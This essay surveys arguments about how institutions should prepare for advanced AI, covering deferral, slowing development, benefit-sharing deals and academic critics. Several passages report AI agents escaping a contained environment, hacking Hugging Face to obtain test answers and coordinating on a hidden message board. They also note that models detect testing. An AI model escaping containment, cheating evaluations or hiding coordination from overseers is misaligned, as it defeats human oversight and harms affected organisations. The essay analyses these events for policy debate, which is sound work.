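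Weyl and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Technical standards that could support such credentials already exist. The harder part is getting financial regulators, online platforms and the government offices that issue identity documents to agree on a system that none of them can build alone.

### When reform removes a control that people need

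One objection to this whole approach is that organisations that redesign themselves quickly tend to break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely (2026), a business consultant, raises it in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a short essay on the launch of STABL, and replies that doing nothing is not neutral, because AI tools arrive anyway and existing habits then determine how people use them. This reply shows that delay has drawbacks, but not that any particular control is safe to remove.

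India's experience shows how serious the danger can be. Weyl and colleagues describe India Stack, shared digital services that include biometric identification for more than 1.3 billion people and free instant payments. It gave hundreds of millions of people access to financial services and let the government send them money directly. But when the system failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations, pensions and welfare payments, and low-caste, tribal and migrant communities suffered most. A local official with the authority to check a paper document and hand over the rations would have slowed the process but caught these errors.

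Respondents to a canvass by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center also argue for keeping ways to challenge decisions. In *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, Marc Rotenberg, director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that individuals cannot be expected to find errors in complex systems alone and need help from courts, regulators and ombudspersons.

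A human check can also be necessary because AI is unreliable. Narayanan gives the example of an AI agent that is 70 percent accurate. It might do the same 70 percent of tasks correctly every time, in which case an office could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing on any given task, in which case someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent tests it examined distinguished between these cases. An office that removed its checks based on the overall score could be making a serious mistake.

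Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Applied to their own programme, this principle favours reforms that are easy to reverse. A drug regulator could offer a faster route to a limited number of drugs, keep the ordinary route for the rest, and decide beforehand how many serious side effects or withdrawals would lead it to close the faster route. It would also have to keep enough experienced staff to run the ordinary route, because replacing them would take much longer than restoring a rule.

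## The case for waiting, or for slowing AI first

Even an easily reversed reform takes up the time of people who could be working on something else. Supporters of deferral would rather those people worked on alignment and left most other problems to more capable AI. Other critics think no amount of preparation can keep up with AI development at its present speed, and would slow that development before doing anything else.

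### Leaving problems to aligned AI

The argument for deferring preparation, such as drafting a space treaty, rests on two possible outcomes. If people build superintelligence and fail to align it, it takes control and the treaty is useless. If they succeed, they can ask it for a better treaty than any committee could write today. Only alignment work affects which outcome occurs, so on this view it is the only work worth doing now.

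*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents the argument for waiting to answer it, but concedes that it is often right, for example about searching for new drugs by hand. Suppose a team finds one promising molecule a year, and three years from now an AI system starts finding 100 a year. The system would match the team's three years of work in eleven days. The team's work might get a drug to a few patients sooner, but the team could probably have done more good elsewhere.

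People who start early can also work on the wrong problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that before AI's radical effects appeared, nobody knew what form they would take, so it was hard to design the right policies even where governments were willing to act. People who wait will understand the problem better and have better tools for solving it.

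Some researchers are very confident in the pessimistic half of the argument. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If that is right, there will be no wealth from superintelligence to share out, and plans for doing so will be useless.

The optimistic view assumes that an AI that does what its users want will also solve the problems those users create for one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could fail. Governments and companies now depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy things, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests. As AI gets better at people's jobs, organisations come under pressure to employ fewer people, and those that resist lose out to competitors.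 A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People in general could lose control of the economy and the state even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly.

A supporter of deferral could reply that people would ask aligned AI how to stop this. But they would need to ask while they still had enough influence to act on the answer.

### A test for what can wait

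MacAskill and Moorhouse accept deferral for some problems and reject it for others. Their reasons amount to three questions:

- Does the problem arrive before AI can help with it?
- Does a chance to deal with it close early?
- Can work done now change when AI's help comes, what kind of help it is, or who gets it?

A yes to any of them is a reason to start now.

Autonomous weapons are one issue where acting early has an advantage over waiting for more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that governments are setting laws and norms for these weapons now, and that the results could affect how far countries build up drone armies later. In ten years, governments could already own the drones and have planned their defence around them. Diplomats would then have to persuade them to give up much more than today, even if a superintelligent adviser could write a better treaty.

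MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which means building materials and machines at the scale of molecules. They expect it to arrive late in an intelligence explosion, when very capable AI should be available to help. It is also hard to name a decision about it that must be made this decade, or a dataset that would make AI helpful sooner. They would still like a few people to become experts, because nanotechnology could affect other problems.

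The chance to choose who decides how superintelligence is used can pass without anyone noticing. Political terms last years, and replacing the head of a company can take months or longer. If superintelligence arrives mid-term, those decisions will fall to the leaders whom voters and company boards have already chosen. Advice from a superintelligence cannot change that choice afterwards unless the people in power agree.

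Researchers can make AI useful in a subject some months sooner by collecting good data and writing precise questions about it. Those months could make a large difference during an intelligence explosion. Developers can decide whether an AI adviser flatters politicians or challenges their opinions. Governments can influence whether the best advice reaches many people or only a few company leaders. Better advice may still go unused, because officials often choose advisers for loyalty or personal acquaintance even when impartial experts are available, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe.

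This part of the test is too easy to pass. Almost every subject has some data worth collecting early, even nanotechnology if one looks hard enough. Passing also shows only that early work has some value. Supporters of deferral claim that alignment work has more, so they could accept every example above and still want the next available researcher to work on alignment.

That objection is strong for a young computer scientist choosing a career, or for a donor who could fund either kind of work. It matters less for a specialist in the law of war, who would probably contribute little to alignment research but could help draft a weapons treaty. Universities employ many such specialists, so a university often does not have to choose between alignment and other preparation.

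### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that rival countries, such as the United States and China, agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, and that the winner promise to respect the other's sovereignty. The proposal relies on what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, because neither side yet knows which of them will gain.

A simple model shows when such a deal is worth making. Two rivals are equally likely to win. Without a deal, the winner takes everything, and with one, the winner keeps 80 percent and the loser gets 20 percent. In the model, the value of a share of the world's resources is its square root, so going from nothing to a fifth matters more than going from four fifths to everything.

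| | Value if it wins | Value if it loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, no deal | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Square root, 80/20 deal | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Proportional, no deal | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional, 80/20 deal | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The deal raises each side's expected value from 0.50 to 0.67 if value is the square root of the share, but gains nothing if value is proportional to the share.

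The square root is a reasonable assumption for wealth, but less so for power. If superintelligence makes the world vastly richer, a country with a fifth of the wealth could still provide food, housing and medical care for everyone in it. But a government that wants to dominate its rival may care just as much about the last fifth of power as about the first. The loser's fifth may also be worth very little if the winner can use the other four fifths to take it away.

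In the square-root version, a country also expects to gain from the 80/20 deal only if it thinks its chance of winning is below about 81 percent. If both sides believe they have an 85 percent chance, both will refuse, although at least one of them must be badly wrong. As one side pulls ahead, it has less reason to sign, so the opportunity for a deal might close well before superintelligence arrives.

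The main difficulty is enforcement. Once a country has won the race to superintelligence, keeping its promise reduces the value of its position from 1 to 0.89. Countries usually keep burdensome promises partly because others can retaliate with sanctions or force, but a country that controls superintelligence might have nothing to fear from either. Its rival can foresee this, so it has little reason to slow down or make other concessions in exchange for the promise.

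MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI could help make such commitments credible. Each country might build the agreed division into the rules its AI systems follow, and let the other country check that the systems comply. This would require alignment methods that work and inspectors with access to a rival's most secret systems. Lawyers could draft the agreement now, but without progress on alignment and inspection, neither country would have much reason to trust it.

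If the two sides trusted the deal, it would also make the race less dangerous. The difference between winning and losing would shrink from 1 to 0.45, so each side would have less reason to neglect safety for speed.

### Why some would slow AI first

People who want to slow AI down doubt that society can prepare in time. Gabe and Shimi (2026) offer a general explanation in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that people find a new technology's destructive uses first because destroying is easier than building. This causes a shock, a period in which society does not yet know how to handle the harmful uses. Society then gradually adapts through laws, cultural norms and treaties.

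The main example is nuclear technology. Civilian nuclear electricity generation began about a decade after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years since those attacks, and nuclear power has caused fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources.

The process fails if new shocks arrive before institutions have absorbed the old ones. A society that needs ten years to absorb a shock will cope with one every 20 years, but with one every two years it will be dealing with about five at once. Gabe and Shimi think something like this has happened in recent decades, because technology has accelerated while institutions have become weaker and more rigid. They blame this mismatch for the harm done by social media and by industrially engineered junk food.

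Their nuclear example is less reassuring about the past than they suggest. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed that war had begun, and an officer named Arkhipov had to persuade him not to launch a nuclear torpedo, so institutions did not prevent disaster on their own. Bombs also probably came before power stations because governments fighting a world war paid for a weapon, not because destruction is physically easier.

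Gabe and Shimi conclude that human extinction is the default result if AI development continues as it has, but they leave most of the argument for a later article. Their model of shocks supports a more modest claim, that harm accumulates when technology changes faster than institutions can respond. In the model, this happens because technology changes too quickly and because institutions have become too rigid, and slowing AI would address only the first cause. Rigid institutions need the kind of reform that Kapoor and colleagues propose, however fast technology moves.

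Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, wrote in June that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He added that legislatures often have good reasons to move slowly, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. A legislature that speeds up to match AI might therefore pass worse laws.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues that even the companies building AI are not ready for it. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes how a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their contained environment, gained internet access through the company's own systems and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test. The agents had been coordinating on a hidden message board that OpenAI failed to notice for months.

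In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in the company's safety framework, which by Bilge's account requires it to halt development if a model reaches that rating. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had also dismantled the team that assessed such dangers, which OpenAI denied.

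AI companies generally plan to test a model and release it only if the tests go well. Bilge objects that testing an agent means running it on a computer, from which it may escape. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a test at the time, and many others were still in training. Models can also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. And a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out.

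This is good evidence against relying on pre-release tests, but weaker evidence that society cannot adapt, since the attack did limited damage and OpenAI did pause some of its work. However, the pause came after the escape, and a more capable group of agents might do far more harm before anyone noticed.

Advocates of slowing down disagree about how far to go. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare.

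### What the AI companies offered

On 12 September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies publicly supported slowing down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed an essay by Amodei within nine hours of its publication.

Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing course in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

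Amodei proposes to slow training, not stop it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

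Amodei saw little sense in a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This reasoning supports deferring even alignment research until models are more capable. Amodei now considers models capable enough to learn from, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

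The first firm commitments were much smaller. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic would do voluntarily. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the plan, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

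*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, the 14-day wait slows the car to 85, but the driver needs to stop.

The figures support at least part of this complaint. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models remain once AI is fully improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to about 12 to 18 months, near the low end of the year or two that Amodei wanted. These totals assume that each wait delays the next model by its full length. The actual delay could be shorter, because the restriction applies only to the newest model and staff could keep using older models to improve the next one.

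A company that waits alone also risks losing its place to one that does not. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese companies will pull ahead. Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude in China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise their proposals would look like an attempt to gain control of regulation.

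Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for everyone in it. That is a good reason for people outside the companies to set the limits and check that the companies obey them, though it does not make the proposal insincere or wrong.

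### Whether slowing and preparing compete

In a few cases, slowing AI and preparing for it conflict directly. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want useful superintelligent advice to arrive earlier, if that doesn't raise other catastrophic risks. Someone who thinks nobody can yet control a superintelligence would want it to arrive later, however useful its advice.

They also suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner could slow it. If developers make more of the possible improvements to algorithms now, fewer will remain when AI begins to improve itself. Self-improving software would then run short of chips earlier, and the period of fastest change would be less extreme. This might work if the early systems are safe. Someone who wants a ban would see it as taking the main risk sooner in the hope of reducing a later one.

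For most institutional reforms, though, slowing AI and preparing for it complement each other. Suppose that reforming a drug regulator takes five years and the AI that makes reform urgent is three years away. If work starts now, a two-year delay to AI is enough. If everyone spends the next two years arguing for a slowdown and only then starts the reform, the delay has to be four years. Starting a year earlier shortens the delay needed by a year. A longer delay is harder to negotiate and makes patients wait longer for any treatments AI would have found.

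A delay also does little for an institution that doesn't use it to prepare. Amodei would use the time for alignment research and wants society to have longer to deliberate about AI. Both are worthwhile, but hospitals would still have to train their security staff, and regulators would still have to rewrite the rules for clinical trials.

A slowdown also needs preparation. Governments have to decide what to limit and how to detect cheating, and evaluators have to learn how each company works. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that without international agreement, safety rules could favour countries that ignore them. They also propose that machine-learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Those researchers will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs, so this too would have to happen early.

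Even someone who supports a complete ban has reason to want treaty lawyers, inspectors and organised researchers ready in advance. Supporters of a ban and supporters of a delay disagree mainly over plans for life after superintelligence, such as how to share the wealth it creates. A campaigner for prohibition may worry that such plans make superintelligence seem inevitable. The AI Futures Project expects only to delay superintelligence, so it would need the plans finished by 2040.

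## The case against planning around superintelligence

Some critics, mostly academics, think nearly all talk of superintelligence, including warnings about it, makes it seem inevitable. They want scholars and journalists to challenge forecasts of superintelligence and study the AI systems that already affect people.

Critics claim that the forecast of superintelligence is false, that planning around it helps AI companies, and that this planning takes attention from present harms. Each claim needs different evidence, and a critic can hold one without the others. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, calls AI progress "spell-binding" in The Logic's *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects* (2026). He objects to AGI as a goal because, he says, reaching it would end democracy, shared prosperity and jobs.

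### How a forecast gives companies authority

O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the systems they warn about, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. If superintelligence is inevitable, the only question left is who should build it, and a company that often warns about the danger can present itself as the safest choice. It can then ask for huge investment, few rules and the freedom to decide for everyone else.

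O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks universities and news media help manufacture this sense of inevitability. Universities that want industry funding set up AI safety centres and publish papers on when AGI will arrive, which gives speculation scholarly authority. Reporters, often relying on the companies for information, treat each better model as a step towards AGI. Investors, young researchers and governments act on the expectation that AGI is coming, and other kinds of AI research lose money and people.

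This argument fits badly with the claim that the forecast is false. If money and talent can bring superintelligence closer, the forecast might come true because people believed it, and society would still have to cope with the result.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) traces some of the companies' authority to the word "AI", which covers chatbots, small programs that look for tumours in scans, data centres, and machines that do not exist. The linguist Bender (2026) calls grouping these together part of the marketing pitch. It lets people defend one technology by citing the merits of another. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI", while expecting the world to burn a lot more fossil fuel within five years. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that climate research mostly uses small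 predictive programs, which need far less energy than the large language models behind the boom in data centres.

Treating AI as a single agent can also excuse the people who made it. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures in the Hugging Face attack look like the work of unpredictable machines. But the attack could have involved both security failures and unpredictable machines. The owner of a dangerous animal can be liable for an injury that nobody ordered, and a court could treat OpenAI the same way. Engineers would still need to know why the agents began coordinating on a hidden message board, which calling them ordinary software does not explain.

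### AI as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, think the usual comparison between AI and a mind is a mistake. They compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations among people. This idea comes from their earlier paper with two colleagues, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which calls the picture of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". *AI as Normal Technology*, by contrast, compares AI to electricity.

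Social technologies work by summarising. Nobody can keep track of millions of people, so a market reduces a harvest to a price, and a bureaucracy reduces a household to a census category. Farrell and Shalizi call these summaries coarse-grainings, a term from complexity science. A large language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, and people can use it by writing in ordinary language.

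Every summary leaves something out, and some people are worse off as a result. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain store owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated, but the system looked technical and they found it hard to explain the problem. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar disputes over AI. The people who are worse off may find it even harder to explain their complaint, because nobody fully understands what a language model discards.

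They also argue that AI will not replace politics, because officials don't only carry out orders but also choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. The US War Production Board, for example, had to balance the needs of the war against those of civilians. A computer can look for the cheapest way to build a given number of tanks, but someone has to decide how many refrigerators to give up for each tank. Some enthusiasts overlook these choices when they picture government as a chain of command in which officials garble the leader's orders, and expect AI to carry out the orders exactly.

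This part of the argument holds however capable AI becomes, because a superintelligence would also lack a common measure. It shows that no machine can discover the objectively right trade-off, but not that people will keep making the choice. A ruler with an automated army could impose whatever trade-off the ruler or a machine preferred. Farrell and Shalizi respond that autocrats depend on faulty summaries too. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. This is a reason to expect an automated autocracy to govern terribly, but not to expect it to lose power, since Mao's government survived the famine.

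Another part of the argument does depend on the technology. Statistical models gain accuracy on common cases by losing it on rare ones, so Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to handle novelty badly. A human official may realise that a strange case means the rule needs rethinking, while a program may apply the rule with misplaced confidence. AI has produced new mathematical proofs, so it is hard to argue that these models fail at everything new. But people and computers can check a proof, and there is no such check on whether a pension office has understood an applicant who fits none of its categories.

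### Whether the forecast is false

The critics are less united about AI's future than their tone suggests. Luccioni and LaCroix write that superintelligence may never come. Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict the future and allow that AI may become very important. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is too ill-defined to aim at. OpenAI publicly defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but according to reports the paper cites, the company's agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a few very popular products without replacing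 most human work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "illusion of consensus" for cases where people share a word and assume they share a goal. The paper is about what researchers should build, but a university that started a programme to "prepare for AGI" could make the same mistake.

The forecast is too vague to test unless it is broken into parts. It would count against the forecast if AI improved only at tasks with checkable answers for several years, or if ever-higher spending produced ever-smaller gains. It would count in its favour if AI systems could do a research group's whole job in many fields, including choosing the questions, and experts judging blind rated the work as good as the best human research.

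Neither has happened yet, but events since O'Sullivan's essay appeared in December 2025 have favoured the forecast. AI's mathematical proofs and the share of Anthropic's research that it now completes support the forecast, while the rejection of AI agents' open-ended papers counts against it. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an experiment in which programmers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24 percent but took 19 percent longer with them. The experiment tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to those of late 2026. Past missed deadlines show that forecasters are bad at predicting dates, but they are not evidence that today's systems are about to stall.

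An institution doesn't always need to estimate the chance of superintelligence before it acts. Suppose a law school can spend a year studying workplace surveillance, which would do 10 units of good whatever happens, or rights for digital minds, which would do 100 if superintelligence arrives and none if it doesn't. The work on digital minds is better only if the chance of superintelligence is above 10 percent. The case for a project that is useful either way, such as repairing flaws in hospital computers, doesn't depend on that estimate.

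O'Sullivan would distrust the figure of 100. Effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to try to do the most good, has made superintelligence a priority partly because a small chance of a vast catastrophe can outweigh any present harm. If the imagined benefit were 10,000 units, a chance above 0.1 percent would be enough, but nobody can reliably measure the benefit or the chance. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with work worth doing under both forecasts, though it does not show that the more speculative work is worthless.

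### Whether planning for it helps the companies

In the classic moral panic described by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, the press and public figures exaggerate a threat from a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic is inverted, because the industry's own leaders spread the alarm. A warning that a product could destroy civilisation advertises the product's power, and it can also justify expensive licensing rules that large companies can afford more easily than small competitors.

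To support this, the critics would need to show that investment rises after warnings and not just after new products, or that laws follow the companies' proposals and mainly burden their rivals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that warnings increase investment and found none. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm. They also note that industries such as tobacco have usually played down their products' dangers. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper does not come from neutral observers.

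Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that protests against "AI" in general feed the hype, but some of their own examples suggest otherwise. Protesters with a confused idea of AI can still make it harder for a company to expand. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction amid opposition from residents and strain on local resources.

In 2026, AI companies proposed ways to regulate their own industry, as one would expect from O'Sullivan's argument. But the government order that led Anthropic to disable its two best models that year suggests that a reputation for building dangerous technology can also hurt a company's business.

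The forecast can also be useful to politicians. DOGE was Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. Shortly after the 2024 election, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to it whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person said it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. This is one anecdote, and Farrell and Shalizi stress that the cuts had many causes. It still shows the danger of treating a forecast as a timetable, because if AGI came even a few years late, the government would have lost its experts and have nothing to replace them.

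The best reply to O'Sullivan is that if universities left the subject, the companies would keep making forecasts and fewer outsiders could check them. A scholar who studies superintelligence can conclude that the companies are wrong. Such research can strengthen or weaken the companies, depending largely on who pays for it and whether researchers are free to publish unwelcome results.

### Whether it takes attention from present harms

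O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse and sexual violence to train AI systems to filter them out. These workers need better labour law, but O'Sullivan argues that governments are focusing on hypothetical future systems instead.

Attention could mean public concern, legislation, or money and careers. The evidence on public concern is fairly good. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe,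 but did not consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect. But reading five headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and a survey of the public cannot show what legislators do.

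On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where in 2024 the governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, but this is only one state in one year. They also concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

The claim that research on superintelligence displaces research on current technology is most plausible for careers, because a doctoral student who spends four years on the control of superintelligence cannot spend them on warehouse software. The experiments do not address this claim, but someone could test it by counting grants, new posts and doctoral theses on each subject over the past ten years and checking whether one subject grew at the other's expense or both grew together.

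### What the critics would have institutions do

Farrell and Shalizi want computer scientists to join political scientists, sociologists and lawyers in studying what happens when organisations start using AI. For instance, the branches of the US armed forces use such different terms that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise them. A language model could translate between the branches, but some differences in wording reflect differences in how they operate, and a smooth translation might hide those differences until a joint operation went wrong. Researchers could look for such cases before the forces came to rely on the translations. Farrell concedes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, that the social sciences "aren't anywhere near ready to do the job".

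Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals. They want universities and companies to spread computing power across different approaches and to let people affected by a system help choose its purpose.

In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center ask people to describe AI systems as products, not people. Journalists who did so would name the particular system and the company responsible for it. For example, they would name the scoring program a bank used to reject an applicant, rather than write that "AI" rejected her, so readers would know whom to hold responsible.

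Luccioni and LaCroix recommend that governments use existing laws on negligence, competition and consumer protection, and write new ones for particular uses of AI. They also want companies to disclose how much energy and human labour their systems need. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over local uses such as facial recognition, a say for workers over the software that manages them, and publicly owned computing power. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) propose using taxes, competition law and investment in health care and education to encourage AI that extends workers' skills instead of replacing them.

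Much of what the critics propose would also help prepare for advanced AI. Luccioni and LaCroix admire the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, because governments signed it while the science was still developing and set up expert panels to keep it up to date. A similar treaty on AI would be useful whether progress was fast or slow. Weyl, who wants institutions to prepare for much more capable AI, also shares some of the critics' outlook. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of people acting collectively.

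The programme is weakest against the dangers that most worry MacAskill and Moorhouse. O'Sullivan would make developers show that a system is safe before deploying it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing or training. Laws about particular uses may also fail to cover a system that does something lawmakers didn't list. O'Sullivan's proposed international limits on the most dangerous AI research would help, but negotiators could not decide which research to limit without considering what more capable systems might do.

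## What universities could prepare

Negotiators deciding which AI research to limit will need advice from people who understand the research and don't sell the results. Some academics think universities should supply that advice and help society prepare in other ways. *Universities need to step up their AGI game*, from Andrew Maynard's Future of Being Human initiative at Arizona State University, describes a choice between leading society through the arrival of advanced AI and standing by. In *The future of being human*, Maynard (2025) admits that the future gets harder to describe every week, but thinks people can still examine how AI challenges their assumptions.

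In *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI*, Lawrence and Montgomery (2025) of the University of Cambridge want universities to take on the narrower job of connecting the people who develop AI with the people who will use it or feel its effects. A hospital considering a diagnostic system, for example, needs someone who knows both what the developer measured and what happens on a ward. Many universities have a computing department and a teaching hospital in the same city.

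A university can make such connections by lending out its experts. To lead society, academics would have to agree on a direction, which they rarely do. All three writers also argue for the importance of their own employers, so it helps to look at what universities have done so far.

### Research on a society with advanced AI

On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and several colleagues held a workshop on what kind of stable society could follow AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises its 13 talks. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread. He argued that states which look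 after their citizens can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

This disagreement is useful because it turns a general fear into questions researchers can investigate, such as what happens when a third competitor joins. But the workshop produced little that a government could act on. Duvenaud hoped it would make more people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", and worried that it would instead make experts seem to be calmly handling the situation. Duvenaud thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which society respects human interests after AGI.

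Duvenaud also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, and suspects that experts speculate too little because speculation looks amateurish. The format may have contributed, since ten of the 13 recorded talks last eight minutes or less. The institute's summary gives a university affiliation for only five of the speakers, so part of the university's contribution was giving people from non-profits, companies and law schools a place to argue with one another.

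More substantial research could start from existing evidence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Duvenaud co-wrote, warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Political scientists have for decades studied states that depend on oil revenue. They could use that work to find out which laws and institutions kept some of those governments responsive, and whether a country can adopt them after the revenue starts coming in. A doctoral student could finish such a project in four or five years.

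### Assessments that continue for decades

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reports on AI and its effects on society every five years. An international committee leads the study and Stanford University administers it. In *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved* (Winter, 2026), the Lamarr Institute, a German research centre, describes the third report, published in 2026. The report's subjects include scientific discovery, the concentration of AI development in a few organisations, military uses, the trustworthiness of digital media and international governance.

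A series like this lets readers compare what experts believed at regular intervals, which is hard to reconstruct from memory. It is much less useful as a warning system. The second report appeared in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is due in about 2031. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI could match human researchers well within ten years, one or two more reports might appear before it does. The organisers could keep the five-year reports and add a short yearly update on a fixed set of questions.

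### Testing models in public

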